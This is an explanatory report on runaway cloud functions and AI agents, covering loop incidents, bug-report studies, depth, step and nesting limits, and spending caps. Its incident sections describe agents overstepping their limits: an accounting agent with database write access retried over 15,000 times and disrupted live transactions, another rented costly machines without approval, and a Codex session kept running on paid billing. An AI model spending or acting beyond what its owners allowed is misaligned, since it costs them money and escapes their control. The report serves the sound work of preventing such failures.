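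The setting has only two values, Allow and Terminate. A developer whose job needs 40 passes can't raise the limit to 50, as Cui's tool would have permitted, and has to choose between 16 and no limit. With Allow, the job runs forever if a fault in the other company's service makes it keep returning the same marker. Anyone who chooses Allow should add their own limit, for instance by putting a page number in each message and stopping at the highest plausible value. The replies to the second customer also suggested AWS's Step Functions, which coordinates a series of steps from outside the functions, so the loop is an explicit part of the design and the functions don't have to trigger each other.

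AWS hasn't published its reason for choosing 16. A much higher limit would do little harm for a single chain of cheap invocations, since a thousand passes of the order function cost about a third of a cent, but it would do far more harm for loops that branch or make thousands of database reads on each pass. Sixteen makes sense if most legitimate chains are short, which was also Cui's reason for choosing 10. The paging job is a sensible design that doesn't fit this assumption, and any process that works through a list one item at a time could have the same problem.

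### What other providers recommend

Other providers' guidance leaves more of the work to the developer. In *How can I avoid trigger loops?*, Alibaba Cloud tells customers that they must make sure their functions don't trigger themselves. It uses the storage loop as an example and recommends having the function respond only to files in one folder and save its output in another. This prevents the loop only if the developer thinks of it and enters both folder names correctly.

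In the forum post *Cloud Run Functions with Eventrac*, ArnabBatabyal asked why a Google Cloud function that converted files kept processing the same one and producing more and more copies. A reply explained that this was expected behaviour. Google may deliver the same event more than once, and saving the converted file in the original bucket can trigger the function again.

Google Cloud's *Configure event-driven function retries* includes sample code for a function that drops events that are too old. This works well against endless retries, because a retried event keeps its original timestamp. It wouldn't stop the wrong-queue loop, where every pass creates a new message with a new timestamp, so the order for the bolt could circulate for a week without any of its messages being more than a second old.

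## What is known about runaway agents

Most of the cloud incidents above were reported by developers who found the mistake in their own systems and published their bills. The public record on runaway agents is weaker. Two widely repeated stories, with bills of about $50,000 each, mostly circulate second-hand, and some of the agents that people call runaways never looped. The better-documented cases involved much smaller losses. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 incidents from public bug reports, and the largest loss was about $2,150.

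### Two agents asking each other for clarification

In the best-known case, two agents talked to each other for 11 days, at a reported cost of $47,000. The case comes from a first-person account that Teja Kusireddy published in 2025. A team had built four market research agents with LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents, and connected them through Agent2Agent, a standard for sending messages between agents. Two of the four began asking each other for clarification, and each answer led to another question until the team shut the system down.

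This loop is closest to delegation among the three forms of repetition, although neither agent created a new agent. Each message prompted the other agent to run again, much as the two functions in the paging job kept triggering each other through their queues. A careful agent should often ask for clarification, so no single message would have looked wrong. The branching factor was about 1, and the loop cost roughly $3 a minute.

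The published figures are hard to reconcile. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* gives the bill as $127 in the first week and $18,400 in the fourth. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) gives a total of $47,000 over four weeks, which leaves $28,473 for the second and third. If the bill rose every week, the second week must have cost at least $10,000. But if the loop was still running at the end of the fourth week, it had only started in the third. The total may include some days after the fourth week, or other parts of the system may also have been expensive.

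Both of these sources retell the same account. Data Party THU keeps the original's "we", so a reader who finds that version first could mistake it for a second company's experience. Much of the later writing about runaway agents also repeats this story, so the number of articles that mention it does not indicate how well anyone has checked it.

ZenML identifies the company as GetOnStack, which then spent six weeks building message queues, monitoring and cost controls. GetOnStack is now developing a platform for deploying similar systems. That is a natural response to losing $47,000, but it also gives the company a commercial reason to tell the story. The account is plausible, since two agents could certainly get stuck in this way, but the company is the only source for the size of the bill.

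### The accounting agent and the null value

The second case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security subsidiary Mandiant. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the news site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) describes the incident in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

An unnamed global financial-services company used an agent with direct read and write access to its billing databases to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. When the agent came across a corrupted null value (a damaged version of the marker that databases use for an empty field), the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent repeatedly tried and failed to correct the record. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to expensive services and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges.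 It also disrupted live business transactions, and the $50,000 presumably doesn't include the cost of that disruption.

According to Churchill, the agent kept looping within a single run because it retried after every failure. Unlike Lambda, which retries twice, it had no retry limit. Churchill argues that it should have stopped after an error it couldn't resolve and passed the record to a person. Someone eventually caught the loop, but Churchill doesn't explain how they noticed it or how they stopped it.

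The figures imply at least four calls a second, at an average of about $3.33 each. A single model call would need more than 800,000 tokens to cost that much at Opus 5.5's input price, and a model can't process that many and respond in a quarter of a second. So either the agent made many calls in parallel, or much of the money went to something other than the model, as in the Milkie Way incident, where the database accounted for nearly the whole bill. Churchill mentions a burst of paid calls with each attempt, which fits both explanations.

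The accounting agent's loop cost more than $800 a minute, compared with about $3 for the two agents asking for clarification. The bills were almost the same because the slower loop ran more than 250 times as long. A weekly spending review could have caught the slower loop well before it reached $47,000, but it would not have helped with the accounting agent.

Mandiant investigates security incidents, and its report draws on what its own staff and Google's threat researchers observed. This makes it a better source than a company describing the problem its own product solves. But outsiders can't check an anonymous company's invoice, and both headline figures are round numbers. Churchill notes that the press coverage adds no new figures, so the three sources amount to one piece of evidence.

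### Overspending without a loop

In May 2026 an agent ran up an AWS bill of $6,531.30 in 24 hours while trying to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise running internet infrastructure. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the agent rented five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GB of memory. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The agent had no spending limit and didn't need anyone's approval. Its operator asked the community for donations to cover the bill, which AWS later reduced to $1,894.

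Even if all five machines ran for the full 24 hours, the bill comes to $54 per machine per hour, far more than AWS normally charges for machines of this size. Other charges, perhaps for network traffic, probably made up most of the bill.

Nothing in Cross's account of the DN42 case suggests a loop, although people often call it a runaway agent. The agent made a bad purchase, and the machines then cost money for as long as they were on. In the two $50,000 cases, stopping the agent would have stopped all or nearly all of the spending, but in the DN42 case the machines would have kept running and costing money. A limit on the agent's steps might not have helped either, because renting five machines doesn't take many steps.

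An agent can also overspend while doing the work it was assigned. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer reports dividing a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One session used up its subscription allowance and continued through an account that charged for each request, which the developer hadn't intended. This cost about $453 in one day. The case is less dramatic than the others but better documented, because the developer took the figures from a billing export.

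### Smaller cases with better records

The software company Relux Works examined its archive of 3,808 Codex sessions and found that 52 had used half of all input tokens. The company's *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* traces this to goal mode, a setting in which Codex starts the model again 0.03 seconds after each turn. An agent waiting for something to finish has to keep checking, and every check rereads a conversation of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

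The average goal-mode session used about 72 times as many input tokens as the average session without goal mode. People probably choose goal mode for their longest jobs, which would explain some of the difference. But when an agent rereads a long conversation only to learn that nothing has changed, most of those tokens are wasted. The Claude Code build watcher avoids much of this waste by waiting longer between checks.

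Here the agent repeated itself within a session, and the program around the model kept it going. Even if the model had correctly decided to wait, the program would have run it again a fraction of a second later. The subscription's weekly allowance put some limit on these sessions, but as the title suggests, it could run out in a day, after which the user had to wait or pay more.

An agent that delegates work can use billions of tokens without any obvious fault. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by rulestack, describes a single prompt that kept an agent and its helpers running for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived helper agents used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens, or about 106 million each. If all the tokens had been input, they would have cost about $14,300 at Opus 5.5's prices without caching, or about $700 if all of them had been read from the cache. We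 can't tell from the token count whether the work was worth doing, so this may have been a very large job rather than a runaway.

First-hand reports of the third form, in which one run sets up a later one, seem to be rarer. The closest is *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota*, but in that case a background feature of the software started the work, apparently about once a minute.

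Losses in the hundreds or low thousands of dollars rarely make the news, but *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports one. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, caught an agent wasting that amount over a weekend. He said this was "pretty annoying" but not that much money.

### A catalog built from bug reports

In a June 2026 paper, Khan, an independent researcher, took a more systematic approach and searched GitHub, where developers share code and report problems with it. The paper's main contribution is a catalog of cases in which agents used more money or tokens than their owners intended, but it also tests a way to enforce spending caps.

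Khan began with agent projects that at least 1,000 GitHub users had starred, which is roughly like bookmarking them. To qualify, a project also had to offer a budget or token limit, or have a problem report whose title mentioned a cost overrun or runaway spending. Twenty-one projects qualified, including LangChain, AutoGPT and CrewAI. Khan then searched their problem reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and cataloged those that gave a loss in dollars or tokens, explained how the failure happened, or included the maintainers' acknowledgement of the problem.

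The result was 110 entries from 2023 to 2026. Khan classifies 63 as confirmed incidents, 28 as gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 as requests for a budget feature that didn't exist, and 5 as borderline. Each entry quotes the original report and links to it, so readers can check any case, which isn't possible with Mandiant's anonymous company.

In the paper, Khan dates the two searches that produced 109 of the 110 entries to summer and autumn 2025, yet 15 of the entries are from 2026. At least one of those dates must be wrong, which makes the collection process harder to reconstruct but doesn't undermine the individual reports.

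### How far two readers agreed

A second person, who hadn't seen the original labels, classified the entries again. To measure agreement, Khan uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would get by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two raters chose the same label in 101 of 113 comparisons, or 89.4%. (There were slightly more comparisons than entries because some reports had changed their catalog numbers.) Given how often each label occurred, chance alone would have produced about 35% agreement, so

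kappa = (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.84

Khan reports a kappa of 0.837, which is high, but it measures agreement on four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment and feature request. The second rater didn't score the separate division into 63 confirmed incidents and 47 other entries. Of the 110 entries, 82 have one of the two bug labels, so Khan must have decided that at least 19 of those weren't confirmed incidents. That may well be right, but the number 63 depends on one person's judgement, which the kappa doesn't measure. Khan also warns that the boundary between an unfixed bug and a feature request is the weakest part of the scheme. A question like "Can we control the cost?" could be either.

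The raters agreed much less about what had caused each problem. Khan sorted the entries into eight mechanisms, and kappa for that was only 0.44:

| Mechanism | Entries | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | 6 |
| Settings silently ignored | 6 | 3 |
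| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

Two careful people might classify the same entry differently. If an agent keeps retrying and each attempt resends a longer conversation, the entry could count as a retry loop or as growing context. Khan calls the eight groups exploratory, and the counts are best read as rough proportions. Retry loops are probably the most common mechanism in the catalog, but the difference between 13 entries and 11 is too small to be meaningful.

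Many of the entries aren't runaways in the sense used here. Retry loops account for about a quarter of the entries. Delegation fan-out accounts for another tenth, but that group includes failures other than agents multiplying. Khan describes its typical failure as a race, in which agents working at the same time get around a budget check that would have worked for one agent. Suppose five agents each check a shared budget, see $10 left, and spend $8. Together they spend $40 without any of them repeating an action.

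None of the eight groups covers agents that create their own later runs. Such loops may be rare, or the projects in the sample may mostly run agents when a person asks. People may also not recognize these loops, since someone who finds fifty separate runs on a bill may not realize that each one started the next.

### What the incidents have in common

One of the reports comes from a Claude Code user who spent $235 in four days because of a loop in compaction, the step in which the program shortens a long conversation by summarizing it. Compaction is supposed to limit the growing cost of resending the conversation history. A fix arrived within two days, but a later report of the same kind of loop refers to at least ten similar ones from August to December 2025.

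In another entry, the expensive component was a separate one that observed the agent. It sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call, which would cost $8 at Opus 5.5's input price. An owner who checked only the agent's own calls could have missed this expense.

Khan found that developers often fix these bugs quickly, sometimes on the same day, but found no case in which someone prevented the overrun before any user had paid for it. This is weak evidence that prevention is rare, because people write bug reports after something has gone wrong, and a search of those reports will turn up few overruns that someone prevented.

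The catalog therefore shows that separate teams, working on different projects over four years, kept producing software that could spend money without an effective limit. It can't show how often cost failures happen, because Khan chose projects and reports partly for containing them, and nobody knows how many runs took place without one.

The catalog has 18 entries from 2023, 25 from 2024 and 52 from 2025, but far more people were using agents by 2025. Khan doesn't treat the rise as evidence that the problem is getting worse.

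To check whether the pattern was only a product of the search method, Khan examined a second group of 20 projects, ranked by number of stars and without the requirement that they mention cost. Khan read 186 of the 3,461 reports in detail and found 63 that qualified, from 12 of the 20 projects. The main catalog also has 63 confirmed incidents, but this is a coincidence. The result is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to the original 21 projects, although only one person classified the reports, using just the title and first comment for more than half of them. The result shows that 60% of the projects had at least one such report, not how often agents fail, since a popular project may have thousands of users.

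### The size of the losses

The catalog's largest reported loss, which Khan says dominates its total, is about $2,150 (€2,000) that a single user spent unintentionally. The $47,000 story involves about 22 times as much money, and the accounting agent's bill was even larger.

The catalog is likely to miss large losses. A company that loses $50,000 may prefer to negotiate privately with its provider, whereas someone who loses $50 through a bug in a free toolkit can report it publicly in a few minutes. If the company built its agent in-house, there may also be no public project where it could report the problem. The catalog excludes closed products such as the coding tool Cursor, and some of its reports don't give a dollar figure. So $2,150 is not an upper limit on what a runaway agent can cost.

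The famous agent cases tend to involve large bills, as the cloud incidents did. The $235 compaction loop is probably a better guide to what an individual developer should expect, if only because so many other users reported the same fault. The Mandiant case is more relevant to a company that gives an agent access to expensive services without an effective limit, although it is the only case of its kind in this report.

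## Depth and step limits, and what they leave open

If the program running the accounting agent had ended its run after 50 calls, the company would have paid about $170 instead of $50,000. Most agent software offers a limit like this, and it works well against an agent that repeats itself within a single run. But the count restarts at zero in every new run, so the limit does much less against agents that start other agents.

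With a step limit, the program counts the model calls within a single run and ends the run when the count reaches a set number. Some software counts tool calls or whole rounds instead.

A depth counter records how many generations of runs led to the current one. A run that a person starts has depth 0, any run it starts has depth 1, and so on. The system refuses to start a run whose depth would exceed the limit.

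Depth limits and step limits can't replace each other. A step limit of 50 still allows an endless chain of runs with ten steps each. A depth limit of five would not have stopped the accounting agent, because it apparently stayed at depth 0 throughout.

Using both makes the total finite, but not necessarily small. Suppose the step limit is 50, the depth limit is five, and an agent can start one new agent at each step. The number of runs could then reach

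1 + 50 + 50² + 50³ + 50⁴ + 50⁵ = 318,877,551

with up to 50 steps in each, or about 16 billion steps. No real agent is likely to come near that, but neither limit would prevent it.

### Packets and workflows

Depth limits are older than agents. The Internet Protocol has had one since the early 1980s, because two badly configured routers can pass the same packet back and forth. Each packet carries a number, 255 at most, and every router that forwards the packet subtracts at least one. When the number reaches zero, the router discards the packet. The current version of the protocol calls this number the hop limit. As with Lambda's count, the infrastructure, not the sending program, updates the number.

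A router normally forwards a packet once, so a limit on depth also limits the total work. A depth limit alone doesn't do this for agents, because each agent can start several others.

GitHub has a stricter rule for workflows, which are automated jobs that run when something changes in a software project. A workflow that tidies up the code and saves the result changes the project, so it could trigger itself. GitHub gives each workflow run a temporary access token, and with a few exceptions, changes made with this token don't start new workflows. This amounts to a depth limit of zero for most events, with the token identifying which changes came from a workflow. Developers who want one workflow to start another can use a different token, such as a personal one, but they have to prevent loops themselves.

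### Limits in agent frameworks

An agent framework is a library that supplies the tool cycle, so that developers don't have to write their own. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, list the limits that several popular frameworks provide:

- LangChain has a maximum number of iterations, and its documentation warns that disabling it can cause an infinite loop.
- LangGraph, a related library for building agents out of connected steps, has a recursion limit. Despite the name, this counts steps through the workflow and not generations of agents. A run that reaches it ends with an error.
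- OpenAI's Agents SDK has a maximum number of turns and raises an error called MaxTurnsExceeded when a run goes over it.
- CrewAI has a maximum number of iterations per agent, after which the agent has to give its best answer.

A run's cost grows faster than its number of calls. If a developer raises the limit from 50 calls to 100 for one long job, the worst-case cost of every other job almost quadruples, assuming the token figures used earlier and no caching.

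The error raised when an agent reaches its step limit ends only the current run. If the code that started the agent treats the error as an ordinary failure and retries, the new run gets a full allowance of steps.

### Claude Code's nested agents

Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate agent with its own conversation that returns only a summary. Until version 2.1.172, released around June 10, 2026, a subagent couldn't start subagents of its own, which was in effect a depth limit of one. Nesting lets a subagent pass on a messy search and keep the results out of its own conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds.

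Anthropic (2026) introduced a new limit of five levels of nesting to prevent runaway trees of agents working at the same time. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, described the number as a starting point, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*. Anthropic's documentation was outdated and still stated in three places that subagents couldn't start other subagents.

On June 15 a user filed report 68619 in Claude Code's public bug tracker about subagents that kept starting more subagents. NineTwoThree's *The Slot Machine That Codes* (2026) gives a second-hand account of it. The report described chains fifty levels deep, ten times the limit, even though Claude Code has a setting meant to prevent this kind of spawning. In one session the agents used four million tokens in under five minutes, which exhausted the user's allowance for a five-hour period. Anthropic marked the report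 as critical.

If both figures describe the same session, the agents must have formed something close to a single chain. In a single chain, fifty agents would have used 80,000 tokens each, which is plausible. At a branching factor of only 1.1, fifty generations would contain more than 1,100 agents with under 4,000 tokens each, barely enough to read their instructions. Four million input tokens cost $16 at Opus 5.5's price without caching, so the user probably lost more in working time than in money. A system with a higher branching factor and no subscription allowance could have cost far more.

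Version 2.1.181, released on June 18, applied the five-level limit to both background and foreground subagents. Matins (2026), a digest of software releases, reproduces the release notes and explains that the limit had previously applied only to background subagents, which work while the main conversation continues. Foreground subagents, which make the agent that started them wait, could form chains of any length.

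This would explain how agents got past level five, but it's less clear that it resolved report 68619. The release notes don't mention the report, and NineTwoThree found it still open on July 7. NineTwoThree is a consultancy arguing against unattended agents, and at least one part of its account is odd, since it attributes a June 2 outage to subagents starting one another about a week before the release that officially allowed this.

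According to Claude Fast, Claude Code had already been attaching each subagent's identity and its parent's to every request for weeks before the release. An owner who collected these records could have reconstructed the whole fifty-level tree afterwards. But to stop a tree like this from growing, the system must check the lineage, or some other count, every time an agent tries to start another.

Anthropic went further on July 21 with version 2.1.217, which turned nesting off by default. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) lists this as a breaking change because anyone who relied on several levels had to switch them back on. OpenCode, another coding agent, also turned nesting off by default and added an adjustable depth limit, according to NewReleases' *github anomalyco/opencode v1.18.2*. OpenAI's Codex had a default depth limit of one from the start.

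Anthropic has since turned nesting back on. As of late November 2026, the default limit is three levels below the main conversation, and Claude Code enforces it without relying on the model's judgement. When a subagent reaches the limit, Claude Code removes its tool for starting more agents, so the subagent has to do the work itself. A fork, which is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, keeps the tool but gets an error if it tries to use the tool at the limit.

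### Five levels of how many?

Like Lambda's count, a depth limit on agents doesn't limit breadth, even when it works. The table shows how many subagents one task could create if every agent above the last level started the same number.

| Subagents started by each agent | Three levels | Five levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 39 | 363 |
| 10 | 1,110 | 111,110 |

Lowering the depth limit from five levels to three cuts the number of agents about a hundredfold if each agent starts ten others, but it removes only two agents if each starts one. Even with a depth limit of one, the main agent can start a thousand subagents directly.

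Version 2.1.217 therefore also limited how many subagents can run at once, to 20 by default. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*, the limit is meant to keep one message from starting an unlimited number of background agents. When 20 are already running, trying to start another produces an error with an instruction not to retry. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026), Claude then does the work itself or asks the user to raise the limit.

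Like Lambda's concurrency limit, a cap of 20 subagents at a time limits how fast money is spent but not the total amount. Anthropic says Claude can start any number of subagents over a session. If each one costs a dollar and takes ten minutes, running 20 at a time costs $120 an hour, or $5,760 over a 48-hour weekend.

Claude Code doesn't enforce the limit of 20 in sessions that use ultracode mode, and agents in workflows or teams have separate limits. Resuming a finished subagent takes up one of the 20 places, but Claude Code doesn't check whether a place is free, so more than 20 can run at once.

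### A limit on the wrong loop

Suppose a writer agent drafts a report and an evaluator program checks it. If the draft fails, the evaluator sends it back and starts the writer again. The developer has limited the writer to ten calls per run, which cost 76 cents at the earlier prices without caching.

The writer never exceeds its limit, but nothing limits how many drafts the evaluator can reject. If it rejects a thousand, the writer costs $760, even though every run looks correct in the logs. A maximum of three drafts would keep the cost to $2.28. The developer could also limit the total number of calls across all drafts. Lowering the writer's limit from ten calls to five would make each draft cheaper and probably worse, but it wouldn't stop the loop.

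A limit is effective if it covers the whole repeating path and doesn't rely on the model to end the loop. Hou and colleagues illustrate this with the evaluator. A turn limit on the inner agent covers the outer loop only if reaching that limit also ends the outer loop.

Claude Code's step limit can have the same gap. An owner can set a maximum number of turns for a subagent. When the subagent reaches it, Claude Code marks its output as partial, and Claude can resume the subagent. This is sensible if the task was longer than expected. But resuming starts a new run, presumably with a new allowance of turns, so the setting limits each run and not the whole job.

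A step limit probably also would have failed to stop the two agents that asked each other for clarification for 11 days, since answering a question takes only a few calls. Their owner needed a limit on the number of messages in the exchange, or a depth counter passed along with each message.

Anthropic's sample instruction to stop after five tries at improving a web page applies to the right loop, but the limit is in the prompt, so it holds only if the model keeps count and stops after the fifth try. That may happen nearly always, but the instruction isn't an effective bound in this sense.

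### Searching 6,549 projects

Hou and colleagues, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, looked for missing bounds in published agent code. Their July 2026 study defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls, agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. The feedback path is the route by which the result of one round leads to the next. Many of these loops can end, for example when the model gives a final answer, but nothing guarantees that they will.

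The paper's main example is from an open-source project called Bisheng. Its code keeps calling a model for as long as the replies contain tool calls. If a reply contains a call for a web search, the code adds it to the conversation and calls the model again with the longer version. The code has a break command, but it only exits an inner loop that goes through the tool calls in a single reply. The outer loop has no maximum number of model calls and no time limit.

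A simple text search can't find these failures reliably. A developer using LangGraph, for instance, can connect a tool step back to a model step without writing anything that looks like a loop. The researchers therefore built a program called IAL-Scan, which analyses a project's code without running it:

1. It reads the Python files and lists the loops, model and tool calls, changes to stored data, exits and limits.
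2. It adds the connections that the framework creates, such as a tool that the developer registers in one file and the framework calls from another.
3. It combines these into a graph and looks for groups of points that all lead back to one another. It leaves out the exits at this stage, because an exit shows how a loop might stop and not whether it can repeat.
4. It keeps a group if the agent can actually reach it and if repeating it would make costly calls or add to stored data. It discards ordinary repetition, such as reading a list page by page.
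5. It works out what controls each remaining loop, such as a fixed count, the model's output or an error, and checks whether a limit covers the whole path.

In Bisheng's case, the program finds a path from the model call to the longer conversation and back to the model call. It records the loop's exit but doesn't count it as a bound, because the model's output controls whether the loop exits. A framework's default limit does count if it covers the path, so code that relies on such a default shouldn't appear in the results.

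A language model, GPT-5.5, then reviews the candidates and removes those that the code shows to be harmless, but it can't add any. Two of the researchers check the remaining candidates by hand.

The researchers ran this on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub, excluding tutorials and frameworks. The program found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 alerts. The reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In the other six alerts, an effective limit existed but was hard for the program to recognize, for example because the counter was outside the loop.

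| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the system | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through delegation, evaluators or repeated agent runs | 5 | 4 |

One of the tool-call cases is a virtual assistant that Nvidia publishes as an example for other developers to follow. If the language model returns an empty reply, the assistant adds a message asking for "a real output" and tries again, with no limit on retries. The second attempt probably works in most cases. But if something in the conversation causes the empty reply, each retry includes the same problem in a slightly longer conversation, much as the accounting agent kept retrying the same corrupted record.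 A hostile user could also try to trigger this loop.

### What the 68 failures can tell us

The researchers found these failures in code and didn't observe them in operation. They judged that 65 of the 68 could run up costs, but didn't report that any had. Some may need such an unusual series of model replies that no user ever sees more than two or three rounds.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched. Hou and colleagues counted only loops whose missing limit is visible in the code, so this figure measures something different from Khan's finding that 60% of a group of popular projects had at least one qualifying cost report. Khan counted many kinds of cost failure, in projects with a lot of users to report them. Neither figure is the probability that a particular agent will run away.

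The search also missed some failures. The researchers ran two other systems based on GPT-5.5, one of them Codex, on the 264 projects with candidates. These flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan hadn't reported, and the reviewers confirmed seven as real failures. That would mean IAL-Scan found 68 of 75 failures, or about 91%, but the figure is probably too high. The other systems had only three minutes per project, and Codex ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects. Nobody checked the remaining 6,285 projects, where IAL-Scan had found no candidates, for missed failures.

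The result also depends on how GPT-5.5 judges the candidates. In three runs with the same settings, IAL-Scan found the same 340 candidates each time, but the alerts GPT-5.5 kept included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. The published figure comes from the best of the three runs. People checked each of the 68 failures, so they are real, but a developer who runs the tool once could miss several.

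Modelling the frameworks seems worthwhile. Without it, candidates rose from 340 to 910, while confirmed failures among the alerts fell from 68 to 61. The program raised false alarms about loops that a framework already limited and missed loops that a framework had created.

Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks apply a default budget to the whole feedback path, instead of leaving developers to set optional limits on its parts. They also want frameworks to warn about loops that no limit covers. For the evaluator, a default budget would be shared by all the drafts. Such a budget would be harder to apply to an agent that schedules its next run and then exits, because the framework may detect only a program that finished normally. IAL-Scan has limited support for custom schedulers, so a loop of that kind could easily be missing from the 68.

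## Spending caps and why alerts are not enough

Khan tested three step limits, in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a budget of two cents. The agent went over budget in all 30 runs under each limit. In a similar test with a budget of about half a cent, spending under a step limit reached as much as 14 times the budget. The limits worked as designed, but they count steps, and the price of a step depends on the model and the length of the conversation.

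An owner who wants to control the bill therefore needs a limit in dollars, which can take several forms:

- A budget alert sends the owner a message after spending passes a threshold. It stops nothing.
- A cap with a check after each call adds the cost of each finished call to a total, and refuses further calls once the total reaches the cap.
- A cap with reservations sets aside the highest likely cost of a call before making it, and refuses the call if that amount doesn't fit under the cap. Afterwards it returns whatever the call didn't use.

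### How far spending can overshoot

With an alert, the agent keeps spending until the message arrives and somebody acts on it:

overshoot = spending rate × (delay of the alert + time to react)

The accounting agent in Mandiant's report spent more than $800 a minute. An alert delayed by an hour would have arrived after the company had lost the whole $50,000.

With a check after each call, the worst case occurs when the total is just below the cap. The next call passes the check, however much it turns out to cost. If several workers share the cap, each of them can start a call at that moment, so

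overshoot < number of workers × cost of the most expensive call

OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes this effect: requests already in progress when a company's credits run out can still go through and leave a small negative balance. The formula assumes the total includes every finished call. If the records lag, calls keep passing the check during the delay, which adds extra spending equal to the spending rate times the delay.

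With reservations, a call can start only if

spent so far + reserved for calls in progress + highest cost of this call ≤ cap

When a call finishes, its actual cost replaces the estimated cost reserved for it. Spending can't exceed the cap as long as no call costs more than its estimate. If some calls do, spending can exceed the cap by at most the total amount by which they exceeded their estimates.

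For example, a call that sends 108,000 tokens to Opus 5.5 costs 43 cents for the input. If the program limits the reply to 8,000 tokens, the output can add at most 16 cents, so the program reserves 59 cents. If the reply uses 1,000 tokens, it costs 2 cents, and the program returns the other 14 cents to the budget.

Now suppose five agents share a budget of $100, and each makes one 50-cent call a minute. Together they spend $150 an hour.

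| Limit set at $100 | Overshoot |
| --- | --- |
| Alert three hours late, owner reacts at once | $450 |
| Alert three hours late, owner asleep for another eight hours | $1,650 |
| Check after each call | Less than $2.50 |
| Reservation of at least 50 cents per call | None |

### An €80 alert and a €54,000 bill

A 2026 case involving Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, shows how much a delay can cost. *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours* is the billed team's own account. The team had used its project only for user logins for over a year, then added a small feature that generated text with Gemini, Google's language model. The project's browser key, a code that a web page uses to identify the project to Google, had no restrictions on which services it could be used to call. Soon after the team added the feature, a large volume of Gemini requests began overnight. The traffic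 looked automated and was unrelated to the team's users.

The apparent cause was misuse of the key, not a loop, but the alerts would have been just as late for a loop. The team had a budget alert at €80 and one for unusual costs, and both arrived a few hours late. The recorded cost was about €28,000 by the time the team reacted, and the final bill was over €54,000.

A bill of €54,000 over 13 hours averages about €69 a minute, and at that rate spending would have passed €80 in just over a minute. The team attributes the increase from €28,000 to €54,000 to delayed cost reporting. If so, the alert arrived late because of the delay, and the figure they then saw was only about half of what they already owed. At the average rate, the missing €26,000 is more than six hours of spending.

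Google refused to reduce the bill because it classified the charges as valid, since they came from the team's own project. The founder of Milkie Way was more successful with a similar request. Because outcomes vary, an owner can't count on a refund to make up for a late alert.

### What the providers will enforce

OpenAI added hard spending limits on July 22, 2026, according to its *Changelog*. An owner can set a monthly limit for the whole organization or for one project, but traffic continues past the limit unless the owner also turns on enforcement. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that requests over a hard limit fail until the next month begins or someone raises the limit. Enforcement isn't instantaneous, so spending can go slightly over. One user in the forum thread *Track usage and spend by API key* puts the overshoot at 10–20%, but gives no evidence.

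In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed OpenAI's new hard monthly cap for projects because it made it possible to publish a demo without risking bankruptcy. OpenAI later turned these caps into notifications. In *Project limits not being respected*, a developer describes setting a $1 limit on a test project and exceeding it. The developer received a warning email, but the calls kept working. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the limits were no longer hard and that the documentation was wrong. Anyone who relies on a cap could repeat this test for about a dollar.

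Anthropic caps each standard-tier customer's monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the tier. Customers with individually arranged limits have no such cap. An owner can set a lower limit for the organization or for a workspace, which is a section of the account with its own keys. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives no figure for how quickly these limits act. Once spending reaches the tier's cap, every request fails until the first of the next month unless Anthropic raises the cap. If a program treats the error as temporary and retries, each retry will also fail, but the refused calls don't add to the bill.

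One of Google's two systems is a monthly cap on Gemini projects. The cap takes effect after a delay of about ten minutes, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, and customers pay for anything they use in the meantime. At the Firebase team's average rate, ten minutes would have cost about €690. That is far above an €80 cap, but the team would have saved more than €53,000.

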